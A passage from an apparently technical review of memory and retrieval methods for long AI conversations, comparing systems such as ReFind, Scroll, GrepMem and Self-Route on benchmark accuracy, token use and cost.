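| One embedding search | 80.0% | 26.7% |
| ReFind limited to one search | 84.7% | 68.9% |
| Repeated BM25 searches without ReFind's other features | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| ReFind | 93.2% | 89.3% |

Searching more than once gained about four correct answers on S and three on M. These gains are small, and the scores for the long prompt and the embedding search come from another team's paper. On S, repeated searching without the other features did worse than a single search with them. Removing the neighbouring exchanges lowered the S score the most, by 9.2 points.

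With GPT-4o mini, ReFind had the highest average over six benchmarks, 58.2% compared with 53.2% for the graph system HippoRAG 2. But on the 300 questions from LongMemEval, one of the six, ReFind scored 51.3%, HippoRAG 2 50.7% and a single embedding search 50.3%. ReFind's advantage on conversations may therefore depend on using a model that is good at choosing its next search.

ReFind made about five model calls per question and took about 41 seconds in its later runs. The single-search version made two calls and took 14.5 seconds.

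### Scroll: searching with code

*Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) describes Scroll, a system from Alibaba. Scroll lets the model write Python programs that search the log by keyword, load whole sessions into variables, and filter or count them. Only the text that a program prints goes into the model's prompt, so the model can examine a long session without reading all of it.

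One BEAM question was about how many tasks the user had logged for a sprint on 5 November 2024. A keyword search returned messages from the right session with two different numbers, 14 and 17, along with numbers from other sprints. The model loaded that session, picked out the user's messages, found that the message with 17 came later, and answered 17. This took five steps, about 51,000 input tokens and 37 seconds, in a conversation of 10 million tokens.

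With Qwen3.8-Max, Scroll scored 94.8% on LongMemEval-S and 89.6% on LongMemEval-M, a drop of 26 correct answers. Multi-session questions and knowledge updates account for nine each, and preference questions for five. Lin and colleagues explain that the model's code reliably finds one supporting session but often misses some of the evidence when it is spread over several. That fits the first two types but not the preference questions, which each depend on a single session. Their published score for temporal questions on M (93.6%) doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 133, but the overall score implies a drop of about four on those questions.

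Scroll scored 73.1 out of 100 on BEAM's 10-million-token conversations, against 68.0 for Exabase M-1, the best published memory system. The two used different models, so the five-point gap is weak evidence that Scroll's method is better. In a more informative test, Lin and colleagues kept the model the same and replaced the log with summaries written in advance, and the score fell to 19.9. When they kept the log but gave the model ordinary search tools instead of Python, the score fell by only 7.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from keeping the original text.

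Scroll did best on questions whose answers depend on a few exact messages in order. It scored 92.5 on updated facts and 88.1 on contradictions, while the three memory systems with published breakdowns scored at most 75.0 and 58.8, respectively. On summaries, Scroll scored 70.5, lower than the 91.9 scored by Exabase M-1, which processes the history in advance.

Two failures show how an agent can miss evidence that is in the log:

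- A user asked how to map out the route for an upcoming trip. The user had often said that they wanted to avoid tolls, and the grading depended on this. The model assumed that the question was about mapping apps. None of its 14 queries mentioned tolls or cost, and it scored zero.
- For a summary of how the user's travel habits had changed over 18 days, the model loaded previews of all 4,448 messages from that period but mostly read the beginning and end of each session. It missed a three-hour limit on driving, which came up in the middle of a long one, and scored 0.42. This took almost 198,000 input tokens and more than three and a half minutes.

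In both cases the model stopped searching because it judged that it had enough information. A model given the full conversation can also overlook a message, but finding it doesn't depend on choosing search terms that match it.

Scroll used a median of 105,000 input tokens per question on the 10-million-token conversations. That is about 1% of the conversation, but nearly as many tokens as reading a whole LongMemEval-S transcript once. Weaker models can also use Scroll, but they score lower. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller open-weight model, scored 88.8% on LongMemEval-S and 58.1 on the longest BEAM conversations.

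### Exact details and plain text search

GrepMem, described in *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026), is simpler than Scroll. The paper gave a 9-billion-parameter model a context window of only 32,768 tokens. When the window is nearly full, the model writes a summary and continues from it. A program saves every message in a plain text file, which the model can search with regular expressions (patterns for matching text). The model can also request just the number of matching lines.

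They trained the same model separately with each method and tested it on ContextBench, which has inputs of 33,000 to 968,000 tokens:

| Method | Finding exact values | Finding and counting log entries |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 13.9% | 6.6% |
| Hiding old tool results | 20.7% | 6.6% |
| MemGPT-style memory | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| GrepMem | 97.4% | 95.3% |

The two methods that discard text never scored above 21%. The MemGPT-style memory, which also keeps a searchable message history, did slightly better than GrepMem on exact values but used more than three times as many tokens on the benchmark. ContextBench consists of records and service logs, not dialogue, and its questions suit text search unusually well because searching for a record's key finds the record. A question about a conversation may share no words with its evidence.

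Summaries did much better on another of their tests, which asks about the recorded actions of AI agents. Summaries alone scored 45.2%, and GrepMem scored 46.1% while using 2.3 times as many tokens. Many of the questions are about causes and changes that a summary can preserve.

A blog post of 2 December from the company Hatchery, *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026), makes the broader claim that an agent with database queries and search over its own log matches or beats specialized memory systems on all major memory benchmarks, and improves as the model does. The post also reports that strong models gain nothing from notes rewritten between sessions. These results agree with the Scroll and ReFind tests about the value of the original text, but they are the company's own, and the claim about all major benchmarks needs an outside test.

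### Reading everything only when necessary

An older idea combines retrieval with full context for transcripts that do fit. Self-Route, from *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024), first gives the model the retrieved chunks and tells it to write "unanswerable" if they are not enough. Only then does the model get the whole text. The test used nine datasets, mostly of questions about documents:

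| Model | Chunks only | Full text | Self-Route | Answered from chunks | Tokens compared with full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.3 | 49.7 | 46.4 | 77% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 48.7 | 48.9 | 57% | 61% |

GPT-4o refused more often, which cost more tokens but kept its score level with full text. If *p* is the share of questions that the model sends on to the full text, the average cost is roughly

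cost = cost of reading the chunks + p × cost of reading everything

With 5,000 tokens of chunks, a LongMemEval-S transcript of 115,000 tokens and *p* = 0.25, the total is 5,000 + 0.25 × 115,000 = 33,750 tokens, or 29% of full context. Caching would change the comparison, because a transcript that the model rarely reads in full is less likely to be in the cache.

The weakness of Self-Route is that it relies on the model to detect missing information, which is often hard in dialogue. When a search finds only the old value of a changed fact, the chunks appear to answer the question, so nothing triggers a read of the full transcript. When the user never mentioned the subject, the model correctly classifies the question as unanswerable from the chunks, but Self-Route then has to process the full transcript to confirm it.

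Two later methods change the signal. Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also titled *Beyond the Context Window*, measure how uncertain the model is over the first 30 tokens of its answer from the chunks:

H = −(1/30) × Σ over tokens Σ over words P(word) × log P(word)

H is zero when the model puts all its probability on one word at every step. The threshold of 1.2 corresponds to an even split among about three words, since e^1.2 ≈ 3.3. Above it, the system discards the answer and reads the full text. A separate classifier sends questions about the document as a whole straight to full reading. On one benchmark, the system sent 18.2% of questions to the full text and scored 56.9%, compared with 58.4% for full text and 41.2% for retrieval. It cost about 70% less than full text. But a model may be certain of an outdated fact, and Olufadewa and colleagues did not test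 conversations.

In *Route Before Retrieve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model choose between full-context prompting and retrieval before any search, based on the question and details such as the document's type, length and opening lines. With written guidelines, the model chose the better method 70% of the time in one attempt, compared with about 53% without them. These tests used documents rather than chat histories. In a chat history, the type, length and opening are the same for every question, so the model would have to choose from the question alone.

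*LLMRouter* (2026) comes closer to dialogue, with tests on LoCoMo and LongMemEval. But it retrieves the same five pairs of turns for every model and chooses which model should read them. It doesn't choose between the retrieved turns and the full history, so the savings measured on documents remain unconfirmed for conversations.

When a conversation is longer than the context window, a system can't read it all in one prompt. It could read the transcript in parts, much as ConvoMem's block extraction does, but at GPT-6.2 Sol's price of $2 per million input tokens, one pass over a 10-million-token conversation would cost $20 before caching. Scroll's median of 105,000 tokens would cost about 21 cents at the same price.
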